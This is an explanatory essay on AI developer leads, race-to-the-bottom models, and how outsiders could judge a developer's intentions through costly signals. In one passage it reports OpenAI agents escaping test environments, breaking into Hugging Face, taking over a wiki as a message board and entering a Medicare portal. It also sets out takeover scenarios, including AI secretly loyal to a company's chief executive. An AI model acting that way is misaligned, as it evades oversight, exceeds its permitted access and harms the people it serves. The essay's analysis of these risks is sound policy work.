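# What would make an AI developer trustworthy enough to be allowed a large head start?

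## What is a head start, and who would be permitting it?

A few organisations build the most capable AI systems. In the United States the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; in China they include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. A developer's head start, or lead, is how far it is ahead of its nearest rival, measured in time or capability. So far leads have been short. The worry is that one might some day grow so large that everyone else would depend on how the leading developer used it. Some people want to prevent any such lead, while others think one careful developer far in front would be safer than a close race. Both groups need to know what a developer would have to be like before others could reasonably let it get that far ahead.

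In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, which a project has when its technology and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Politicians and executives rarely use the phrase, but Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, finds the same idea in the "robust military superiority" that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has recommended for the United States.

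The definition concerns what a project could do, whether or not it does it. It also depends on the period. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a technology able to conquer the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also matters who holds the advantage. A member of an online reading group on Bostrom's book offered the early American atomic monopoly as an example. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, replied that the United States might plausibly have dominated the world that way, but that any small group inside the country would have found it hard.

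### How a lead of months could grow

While people do most of the research, a three-month lead is small because AI doesn't improve much in that time. The same lead matters more if AI systems take over improving AI. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes the usual scenario, in which the first project to automate its own research builds better AI researchers, those build even better ones, and the project's lead grows. Competitors may start the same process soon afterwards. Whether they catch up depends on how far behind they started and how large the leader's initial burst of progress was.

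The researcher Ajeya Cotra holds the gap in calendar time fixed and gets a similar result. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. If that stays true while research becomes, for illustration, ten times faster, three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years did before. A company three months behind would then be competing against systems that would once have been a generation ahead.

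Cotra's argument about power begins with the claim that societies will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. They will need it to patch the software flaws that AI finds, audit the markets AI trades in, and eventually run their armies. If one company's system is far better than all the others, no other system will be good enough to check it, and people will end up relying on, for example, Anthropic's model Claude to protect them from Claude. The company could then sell the state an AI whose real loyalty is to the chief executive, which would fill the government with something like foreign double agents. Or it could keep its best system in-house and use it as a vast workforce to design weapons that threaten the US military. How likely any of this is depends on the speed of the takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to systems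 far beyond it.

The need for many workers used to be a safeguard on large projects. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million. A project that size needs many people to believe that it is good, or at least tolerable. A developer with an AI workforce could carry one out without having to persuade so many people.

Cotra considers keeping several companies level with one another, but thinks this is hard to engineer and that a tighter race leaves less slack for safety work. Cotra is more interested in requiring companies to offer for sale any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law over the company, with a third party verifying both.

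Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a lead can be dangerous without a sudden explosion in capability. He assumed, following a forecast by the researcher Paul Christiano, that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He reckoned that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the rest; the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of between about four months and three years should be enough.

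In Kokotajlo's model, every project draws on a common pool of published discoveries and on its own secret ones. The leader only needs to have more secret discoveries than the next project, without having to invent more than the rest of the world combined. It also needs to keep them secret for a few years, which is easier for one company than for a national economy. He put the chance that some single project would gain the ability to take over at 30 percent or more.

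By early 2021 he had concluded, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that his "original argument was wrong." He had confused a lead measured in discoveries with a lead measured in time. The lead in years is the leader's surplus of discoveries divided by the number the follower makes in a year. A project that is 100 discoveries ahead of a rival making 100 a year has a lead of one year. If everyone speeds up tenfold and the leader is still 100 discoveries ahead, the lead drops to about five weeks.

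His analogy is two identical cars accelerating up a ramp, three seconds apart. The distance between them grows while the time gap stays at three seconds. But if most of the acceleration comes from a wind, representing public research, that blows on both cars, the distance grows only slightly and the time gap shrinks dramatically.

Whether Cotra's conclusion holds therefore depends largely on where the acceleration comes from. If each company's own AI does the research in secret, the two-car picture is about right and the conclusion follows. If most of the acceleration comes from publications, leaks and products anyone can buy, the lead disappears. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. A commenter also asked whether the power to dominate depends on the distance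 between the cars rather than the time between them, in which case even a short lead could be decisive. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe", which seems fair.

### Reasons to doubt that such a lead can arise or last

In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026), a fellow at the Hudson Institute, argues that a breakaway lead is unlikely. It would require a breakthrough that the leader could defend, and Chinese developers have become fast followers, usually months behind and at a fraction of the cost. Drexel added in June that even many bullish researchers were growing sceptical of a self-improvement takeoff. That claim has held up less well, since by 1 December tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) were citing recent updates towards shorter timelines in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*.

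Theft is another reason. A rival can wipe out a lead almost overnight by copying the leader's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or by training its own system on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, regards the American lead as close to illusory because the leading companies are not on course to secure themselves against a hostile state.

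Mateusz doubts a more basic assumption, that a much more powerful actor can dominate others. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and failed in all three. The few dozen or few hundred inhabitants of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have stone-age technology and have fought off every attempt at contact. These are good examples of how hard it is to impose one's will by morally acceptable means, but a leader indifferent to morality would find it easier, and that is the kind of leader most worth worrying about.

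The state might also take the lead from the developer. In the 2014 reading group, Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing the world's resources without serious repercussions. A commenter called Linch made a related objection to Cotra, expecting the AI companies to be partly or fully nationalised and the executive branch to decide what the models are trained to value. If so, the state would hold the lead instead, which has its own dangers.

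### How far apart the developers are in late 2026

Nobody is close to having a decisive strategic advantage today. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of the capability index kept by the research group Epoch AI has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gets similar figures from its own tests. In April it placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that model, released in June, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December.

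The latest reports differ on how far behind Chinese models are. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A week later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that the Chinese company had matched an American closed model within 93 days, though it was still 11 to 12 points below the best closed models on a separate index.

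Some other measures show hardly any gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as almost completely closed, and The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7 percent. The scores in CAISI's assessment suggest why such numbers mislead. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 92.9. On ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks, they scored 21.4 and 57.2. A test that every good model nearly passes cannot separate them, so hard tests are the ones to look at for a question about power. In July, British and American government testers examined the cyber skills of another Moonshot model, Kimi K3. It scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2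 for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

The true lead is harder to measure than these figures suggest. Companies use some models internally without releasing them, so public comparisons can miss the best ones. China is also close partly because it draws on the leaders through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage, so tilmanr and Schaeffer would rather know what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. Parrack gives more weight to computing power, where the American advantage is about nine to one. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. That advantage should matter more as AI does more of the research.

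### What the developer wants, what it can do, and what could stop it

To judge whether a leading developer is trustworthy, it helps to ask separately what the people in charge want, what they can do, and what could stop them, rather than treat trustworthiness as one quality, as people tend to. Kokotajlo imagined a project that could take over the world but instead used its position to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects, so it had the ability without the ill will. A developer with bad intentions might do little harm if it had a three-month lead and a strong government over it. But a growing lead weakens whatever could stop the developer without improving what its leaders want, so the outcome depends increasingly on their intentions.

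Good intentions also don't help if the developer cannot control what it builds. An AI system acts on the dispositions its training produced, which can differ from those anyone intended. Parrack recounts that over the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, broke into the AI model host Hugging Face, took over a German wiki to use as a message board and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has backed calls to slow the technology down and may well have meant it, but wanting caution does not keep an agent inside its test environment. A well-meaning developer could do enormous damage if its systems were far more capable and it controlled them no better.

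This danger does not depend on anyone gaining a decisive advantage. Mateusz observes that an AI system might be able to destabilise civilisation without being able to give any side victory. A developer's skill at controlling its AI is reassuring only if the people in charge have good intentions, because a small group planning a coup would also want a perfectly obedient system.

### Who does the permitting

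A permitting party is anyone who could slow, block or match the leader and chooses not to. Governments are the obvious example, and they sometimes refuse permission. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) mentions that the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June. Chip suppliers can refuse to sell, or governments can forbid them to. Rivals can spend more, pool their efforts or bargain. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects Beijing to reject any agreement that would keep China permanently in second place. Employees can leave or refuse to do the work while the developer still needs them. Voters can act through their governments, though elections are slow compared with the pace 80,000 Hours envisions.

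Permission in this sense is often just a failure to act. A supplier that fills orders as they come in is permitting the lead, and so is a legislature that has not yet addressed the subject. They may not know there is anything to decide. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early on and keep their discoveries to themselves, which makes it hard for outsiders to see the lead and object to it. Once a developer has a decisive strategic advantage, its position no longer depends on anyone's permission. The parties who might refuse therefore have to judge the developer earlier, while its character and the size of its lead are still uncertain.

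They would look for friendliness factors, which are features of a developer that make it less likely to misuse a large lead. Misuse here means using the lead to gain or keep power without legitimate consent. (The older term "friendly AI" concerns the machine's goals.) The candidate factors are the developer's goals, the character of its leaders, rules or bodies that can remove those leaders against their will, how much outsiders can check, whom the AI systems obey, and whether a company, a government or a coalition holds the lead. A developer could do well on all of these and still lack the skill to build an AI that does what the developer intends.

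## Why might one large lead be safer than a close race?

The main argument for letting one developer get far ahead is that it would have more time to prevent accidents. Making an advanced AI system safe takes time, because researchers have to test it, find out why it misbehaves and sometimes train it again. A developer with a one-year lead can stop for two months to do this work and still be first, but one with a two-week lead would lose first place, perhaps to a rival that skipped the work. Governments may feel the same pressure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind.

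*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how extra time would affect the danger in the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this period lasts 18 months, and three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. A year of safety research at the ordinary rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Gan took the main inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates. Delay also adds danger in the model, because a dangerous system stays dangerous for every month it is in use. Slowing down therefore only helps if researchers learn enough in the meantime.

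How much time a lead provides for safety work depends on who secures it. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates that a leading company acting alone would have two to nine months to spend on making its systems safe. That time might be one to three years if the US government secured the lead, and ten years with strong international cooperation.

### The 2013 race model

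*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known formal version of the argument. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

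A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how bad the team thinks a rival's success is. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so the most it can expect from winning is just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. The second team has no reason to cut corners as long as

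s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the rival would take more risk and overtake it. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. A lead of 0.5 reduces that chance to 50 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead of 0.5 allows complete safety.

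The overall risk is the average risk across all the leads that might arise. When µ is 1, the average gap between two teams is one third, so at maximum enmity the average safety level is one third and the risk of disaster is 67 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know less. A team that doesn't know its own capability has a 1/n chance of winning against n − 1 similar rivals. Cutting its safety, s, by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth se. The same cut adds ε/n to the risk of disaster from cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en). For two teams with µ = 1, the risk of disaster is as follows.

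| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk or leaves it unchanged. The risk is lowest when teams know nothing, because a team that knows it is behind or only just ahead has a reason to cut corners. This result surprised the three researchers. More teams usually make things worse. Going from two teams to five at maximum enmity raises the risk from 50 to 80 percent when teams know nothing, and from 67 to 83 percent in the other two cases. *To regulate or not* (2019) gives a simple reason to expect this: a larger group is more likely to contain at least one reckless team, which then wins.

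As an exception, having more teams can be safer when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own strength. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the risk of disaster is about 0.5 percent with five teams and about 2 percent with two, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

Under the formula Δ/e, the leader is completely safe once its lead, Δ, is as large as the enmity, e. A bigger lead adds to the leader's power without making it any safer, so the accident argument supports only a lead of limited size. Enmity may come partly from fear of what a rival would do with victory, so a developer that others trust faces less enmity and gets more safety from the same lead.

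People can also work to reduce enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, and OpenAI has promised in its charter to assist a rival under some conditions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds to the model a commitment by developers to share enormous profits, which would make losing the race less bad.

### What later models change

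In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a model in which the weaker side sometimes wins. It calls a race decisive if a small advantage makes victory much more likely. When rivals learn each other's strength, they may relax if they are far apart or drastically cut safety if they are close. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so a race is usually safer when rivals know each other's strength than when they don't. This strengthens the case for a large lead, provided that rivals can see it. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got, and Einstein later regretted supporting the work.

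A small lead can be more dangerous than a tie. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a risky technology over time and choose when to deploy it. If the state that is behind has little chance of winning or doesn't much mind losing, it waits, and the lead is safer than a tie. If it is capable and badly wants to avoid losing, it cuts corners, and the risk falls if it catches up. The paper compares this to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up and those level with each other have too much to lose by cheating, but a runner slightly too far back may see cutting a corner as the only way to win. Chinese developers are capable and, on most measures, several months behind, so the current American lead may be in this dangerous middle range.

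Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when a leader would slow down. Two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Danger begins once the best system gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader pauses or slows, lets the follower catch up, and then both move at the speed of safety research. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. In one example, the rival will never slow down, and the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if it slows down, against 0.3448 if it races at once. The leader therefore races, even though slowing down would reduce its earnings by only about 1.5 percent.

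A lead makes development safer only if the leader gives some of it up to be more careful. Keeping models hidden also makes slowing down harder, because the longer a firm can keep a new model internal, the bigger the advantage it can build before its rival notices and responds. This conflicts with the 2013 finding that risk is lowest when developers don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities.

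Newer findings on the number of competitors mostly match older ones. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that firms shift resources from safety to speed as more competitors enter. Once there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to do more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago News that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. When there are fewer firms, giving each one more resources can make development safer because they spend some of the extra on safety.

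### A test for permitting a lead

These models deal with accidents, but a leader could also build a perfectly safe AI and use it to take power. A permitting party has to weigh the two dangers together. Let d be the chance of a disastrous accident, and let m be the chance of misuse if there is no accident. The chance of avoiding both is (1 − d)(1 − m), so a lead is better than a race if

(1 − d_lead)(1 − m_lead) > (1 − d_race)(1 − m_race).

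Suppose, for illustration, that a race has a 20 percent chance of an accident and a 5 percent chance of misuse. The chance of avoiding both is 0.80 × 0.95, or 0.76. If a lead would halve the accident risk to 10 percent, it is safer than the race only if its misuse risk is below about 16 percent, because 0.90 × 0.84 is about 0.76. That limit is roughly three times the misuse risk in the race. It changes considerably under other assumptions, even if the misuse risk in the race stays at 5 percent.

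| Accident risk in a race | Accident risk with a lead | Highest acceptable misuse risk with a lead |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 16% |
| 20% | 18% | 7% |
| 20% | 0% | 24% |
| 50% | 25% | 37% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 7% |

A leader that could never have an accident would still fail the test if its chance of misusing the lead were above 24 percent. A leader that hardly reduces the accident risk has to be nearly as trustworthy as the field it replaces. The last two rows may explain some of the disagreement about leads. Someone who thinks a race would probably end in disaster should accept a leader that someone less worried about accidents would reject, even if they agree about its character.

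The test is crude because it treats an accident and a seizure of power as equally bad, though people might recover from a dictatorship and could not recover from extinction. The parties deciding whether to permit a lead would also use different numbers in the test. The US government might consider an American lead fairly safe, while the Chinese government might think it would almost certainly be misused.

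It also treats d and m as separate, but they affect each other. A longer lead gives the leader more time for safety work and more opportunity for conquest. If rivals think misuse is likely, their enmity rises, and they may cut corners or try sabotage while they still can. d_lead should include the danger from that period, which is easy to overlook.

Another option besides a lead or a race is a common limit on research by all the companies. In Gan's main case, which has three companies, this stretches the dangerous period from 18 months to 69 but cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4. Nobody has shown that companies or governments could agree on such a limit and keep to it. If they could, a lead would have to be safer than the limit as well as safer than a race.

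The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also consider how many superintelligent systems would exist. If each new system has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values and one defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth will be on humanity's side and can form coalitions with others. They tentatively prefer many systems, though they grant that a long war between the systems might kill human bystanders. A long lead makes a single system more likely, because in their model the first system wins if it can attack before the second has both caught up and built a defence.

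The argument is weaker if a careful leader could raise the 10 percent substantially, which is what the lead is supposed to be for. It also relies on the systems being different from one another. If developers train them in similar ways, the systems may all have the same flaw.

### Two proposals that rely on a lead

One strategy, Cooperative Development, is meant to use a lead without creating a single AI superpower. National and international rules would give trustworthy developers an advantage, which they would use to build defences such as better cybersecurity, protection against engineered diseases and tools for checking whether other AI systems are safe. They would spread these widely before less careful developers caught up. The strategy assumes that dangerous capabilities will reach many people eventually, so the goal is the longest possible gap between responsible and irresponsible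 developers.

Giving a trustworthy developer a large lead would probably work best if making AI safe turned out to be fairly easy and advanced AI were still some way off. If safety is very hard, even a trustworthy developer may fail, and a moratorium looks better. Defences also have to be ready before the attacks they are meant to stop. Regulators would have to identify the trustworthy developers correctly, although every developer has an interest in appearing trustworthy.

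Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) calls on the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028, which would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI. It argues that in a close race, companies would release models faster with fewer safety checks, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. To secure the lead, it recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against Chinese distillation of American models, and support for American AI exports.

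Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that these policies would hold back, so it would gain commercially from the policies even if the argument about safety were wrong. ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, compares the company's confidence on the subject to religious dogma.

The essay reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of last year. When tested with a common method of bypassing safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are a reason to prefer an American leader to a Chinese one, but they don't show that close competition makes American companies careless, and the accident argument depends on that claim.

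A bigger problem is that a national lead over China doesn't give any American company a lead over its domestic rivals. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are so close together that even if China were 24 months behind them, each would still have two rivals that could overtake it. Three companies are enough to produce the 18-month race in Gan's model. A national lead might make it easier for Washington to impose a common limit, which could be the lead's main value for safety, but only if Washington imposed one.

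A lead gained by holding back rivals is safer in one respect than a lead gained by accelerating, because it doesn't shorten the time everyone has to prepare for dangerous systems. The proposed chip controls would hold back rivals. Promoting American exports and adoption may shorten that time, since the revenue could pay for faster research. Lawfare has also published the objection that racing ahead often speeds up competitors, because knowledge about AI leaks so easily.

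### Whether the leader would spend its time on safety

A lead allows a developer to be cautious but doesn't force it to be. The leader in the 2013 model is careful because it knows exactly how dangerous its system is and gains nothing from a disaster. A real leader might underestimate the danger or want to release its next product sooner. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader can also keep racing if safety research has fallen so far behind that waiting for it to catch up is not worthwhile. In that case, the leader is least likely to use its lead for safety when safety research is furthest behind.

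Gan's results are more encouraging. When the danger at full speed is 75 percent, removing the fight over who comes first would close more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between a race and a common limit, even if each company still ignored the danger its work posed to the others. When the danger is 25 percent, it would close 69 percent of the gap. This suggests that competition is a large part of why developers hurry, and that a leader with no close rival would slow down a lot. But the model includes only the companies' own losses. The public would lose much more in a catastrophe, so a company with no close rival might still go faster than the public would want.

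There is a little experimental evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people playing a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose a safe move of one step or an unsafe move of one and a half steps. The unsafe move also paid more but raised the player's own chance of a setback. The researchers' preregistered predictions failed, but they later found in the data that players who were ahead chose the unsafe move less often and players who were behind chose it more often.

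The result is fragile. It holds when both players have just played safe, but even then it is barely significant (p = 0.048, or 0.113 if one ignores how each player began). Among players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe opponent, there is no sign in the estimates that being ahead made them more careful. Winners had also made more unsafe moves than losers on average. If AI development is similar, a developer with a large lead may have taken risks to get it, and there is no strong reason to expect it to become more careful once it is ahead.

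The leading companies have said they want to slow down. In September, Amodei called for slowing development so that safety research could catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of several rivals soon voiced support. Later that month, six AI and chip companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord with the White House that commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit the speed of development or set penalties, and Gan expects the companies to race as fast as before.

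Developers' own plans leave the same gap. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both intend to use roughly human-level AI systems to help make later ones safe. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* asks whether the companies will actually use those systems for safety, since they could use them to make the next model more capable instead. *Ten people on the inside* warns that safety planning focuses too much on the case of a responsible developer with a substantial lead, and recommends preparing for worse situations.

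Even a leader that intended to use its time well might have less of it than it thought. A 2017 list of *things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* comes with a warning that the first very advanced systems will probably be hard to align in many ways. If those systems are as opaque as today's, a few spare months at the end are unlikely to be enough, and the developer would need to have spent the preceding years working towards designs that are easier to align.

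## How can outsiders infer what a powerful actor intends?

To decide whether to permit a lead, outsiders need to estimate how likely the leader is to misuse it. They can't observe intentions directly, and asking doesn't help much, because a developer that planned to seize power would also deny it. Game theorists call such a denial cheap talk, because making it has no direct consequences for the speaker. States have always had this problem with one another, so most of the relevant theory comes from economics and international relations.

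The theory calls an actor's hidden intentions its type. In the simplest case, an actor is either trustworthy or untrustworthy, and observers try to infer its type from what it does. An action is evidence only if one type is more likely to take it than the other. Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that sending a believable signal must therefore hurt a dishonest actor's interests, but it need not hurt an honest actor's.

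How much effort or money a signal takes matters less than whether untrustworthy actors would find it harder to send. *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024) reports an experiment in which people trusted a promise more often when it had taken more effort to send, even though the people who sent these promises were not significantly more trustworthy than the others. A long and expensive safety report could mislead its readers in the same way if a reckless company could produce it as easily as a careful one could.

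### Sunk costs and tied hands

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders sink costs by paying for something up front, such as a troop mobilisation. They tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. Leaders who do follow through avoid this second cost. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war.

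Fearon admitted that real leaders do sometimes bluff. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) gives one possible reason. Mobilising troops costs money whatever happens, but it also improves the chance of winning a war. Bluffing becomes possible in a model that includes both effects.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in 2023 and added two further kinds of cost from later work.

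| Kind of cost | When the actor pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its commitment | Public commitments to test models |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Continuing checks on the use of AI chips |
| Reducible | Now, but it may recover the cost later | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

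Several of these examples are better evidence about the risk of accidents than of misuse, since even a group planning a coup would want obedient models. Patell and Guest (2026) similarly argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that developers already have their own reasons to make models follow instructions, so spending money on this is weak evidence that they would show restraint. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests also checking how easily a company could send the signal without doing what it implies, and whether the signal's meaning changes once companies have an incentive to send it.

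### Reassuring a rival

Fearon's leaders mostly want to show that they are willing to fight. A developer that wants permission for a lead must instead show that it is harmless. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, studied how states that distrust each other might do this. A trustworthy state would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than exploit it, while an untrustworthy state would rather exploit it. Both do worst if they cooperate and the other side does not, so cooperating first is risky. Kydd's main result is that reassurance can work if trustworthy states will take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. A state can then show that it is trustworthy by making a concession that would be too risky for an untrustworthy state.

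Another of Kydd's articles, *Overcoming Mistrust* (2000), supports the common advice to start building trust with small gestures. In a 2005 book, Kydd used the theory to explain the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev reassured the Americans by making concessions that an expansionist leader would not have made. Gorbachev often asked for nothing in return. The laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* also strongly support the direction of the effects that Kydd predicted.

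Yoder is less optimistic and thinks reassuring others is usually harder than making a believable threat. Most of the available gestures hurt honest states too. For example, a peaceful country that cuts its army becomes more vulnerable to everyone, including countries it wasn't trying to reassure. Honest states may therefore stick to small gestures, which dishonest states can copy.

A lack of cooperation can be just as hard to interpret. In the late nineteenth century, the United States protected its industries with tariffs while Britain kept its own market open. The British could not easily tell whether the Americans opposed free trade or were happy to let Britain bear the cost of providing it. Similarly, a developer that refuses to slow down may want power, or it may fear that a worse developer would overtake it.

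### The evidence people actually use

The theory assumes that observers notice costly signals and interpret them sensibly. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo tested this in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), using interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. The study covers British judgements of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American judgements of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

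Political leaders relied heavily on what they already believed and on their impressions from personal meetings. Reagan met Gorbachev at four summits, came to like him, and repeatedly cited these meetings as a reason to believe Gorbachev wanted better relations. Actions that required sacrifice also mattered. Reagan changed his mind about Soviet intentions in the spring of 1988, after Soviet troops had begun to leave Afghanistan and Gorbachev had proposed competitive elections. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's more hawkish defence secretary, didn't revise his beliefs while in office, even though he had seen other concessions that required sacrifice. Similarly, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 greatly worsened President Carter's view of the Soviet Union but not that of Cyrus Vance, his secretary of state.

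Intelligence services mostly inferred intentions from military strength. Yarhi-Milo thinks this was partly because they were good at counting weapons and had no straightforward way to learn what leaders were planning. Their reasoning could be circular, since they used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces, then judged Soviet intentions from those estimates.

Yarhi-Milo did not assess whether either method was accurate, but both failed badly before the Second World War. Neville Chamberlain relied on Hitler's private assurances. In April 1938, the British chiefs of staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but war came in September 1939. Governments could easily make both mistakes with AI. Politicians who meet the heads of AI companies would rely on their personal impressions, while official testers would report what the models can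 do. A minister could have plenty of both kinds of information and still know little about what a company would do with a decisive advantage.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives a more disciplined way to use a signal. Suppose a permitting party starts with even odds that a developer is trustworthy, and that 90 percent of trustworthy developers would publish a safety policy, but so would 60 percent of untrustworthy ones. Out of 100 developers of each type, 90 trustworthy and 60 untrustworthy ones would publish. If the developer publishes a policy, the probability that it is trustworthy therefore rises from 50 percent to 90 out of 150, or 60 percent.

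A more demanding signal would be giving an outside body the power to dismiss the chief executive. If 70 percent of trustworthy developers and 10 percent of untrustworthy ones would do this, then 70 of the 80 that do are trustworthy, and the probability rises to 87.5 percent. This signal is better evidence even though fewer trustworthy developers send it, because the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates. The ratio is 7 to 1 for the demanding signal and only 1.5 to 1 for the safety policy.

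The result also depends on the observer's initial estimate. Someone who started with only a 10 percent estimate that the developer was trustworthy would raise it to 14 percent after the safety policy and 44 percent after the more demanding signal.

Not sending a signal is also evidence. If a developer starts with even odds of being trustworthy, the chance falls to 20 percent if it doesn't publish a safety policy and to 25 percent if it doesn't send the demanding signal. Not publishing a policy is slightly stronger evidence against a developer because publishing one is easy, and almost every trustworthy developer would do it.

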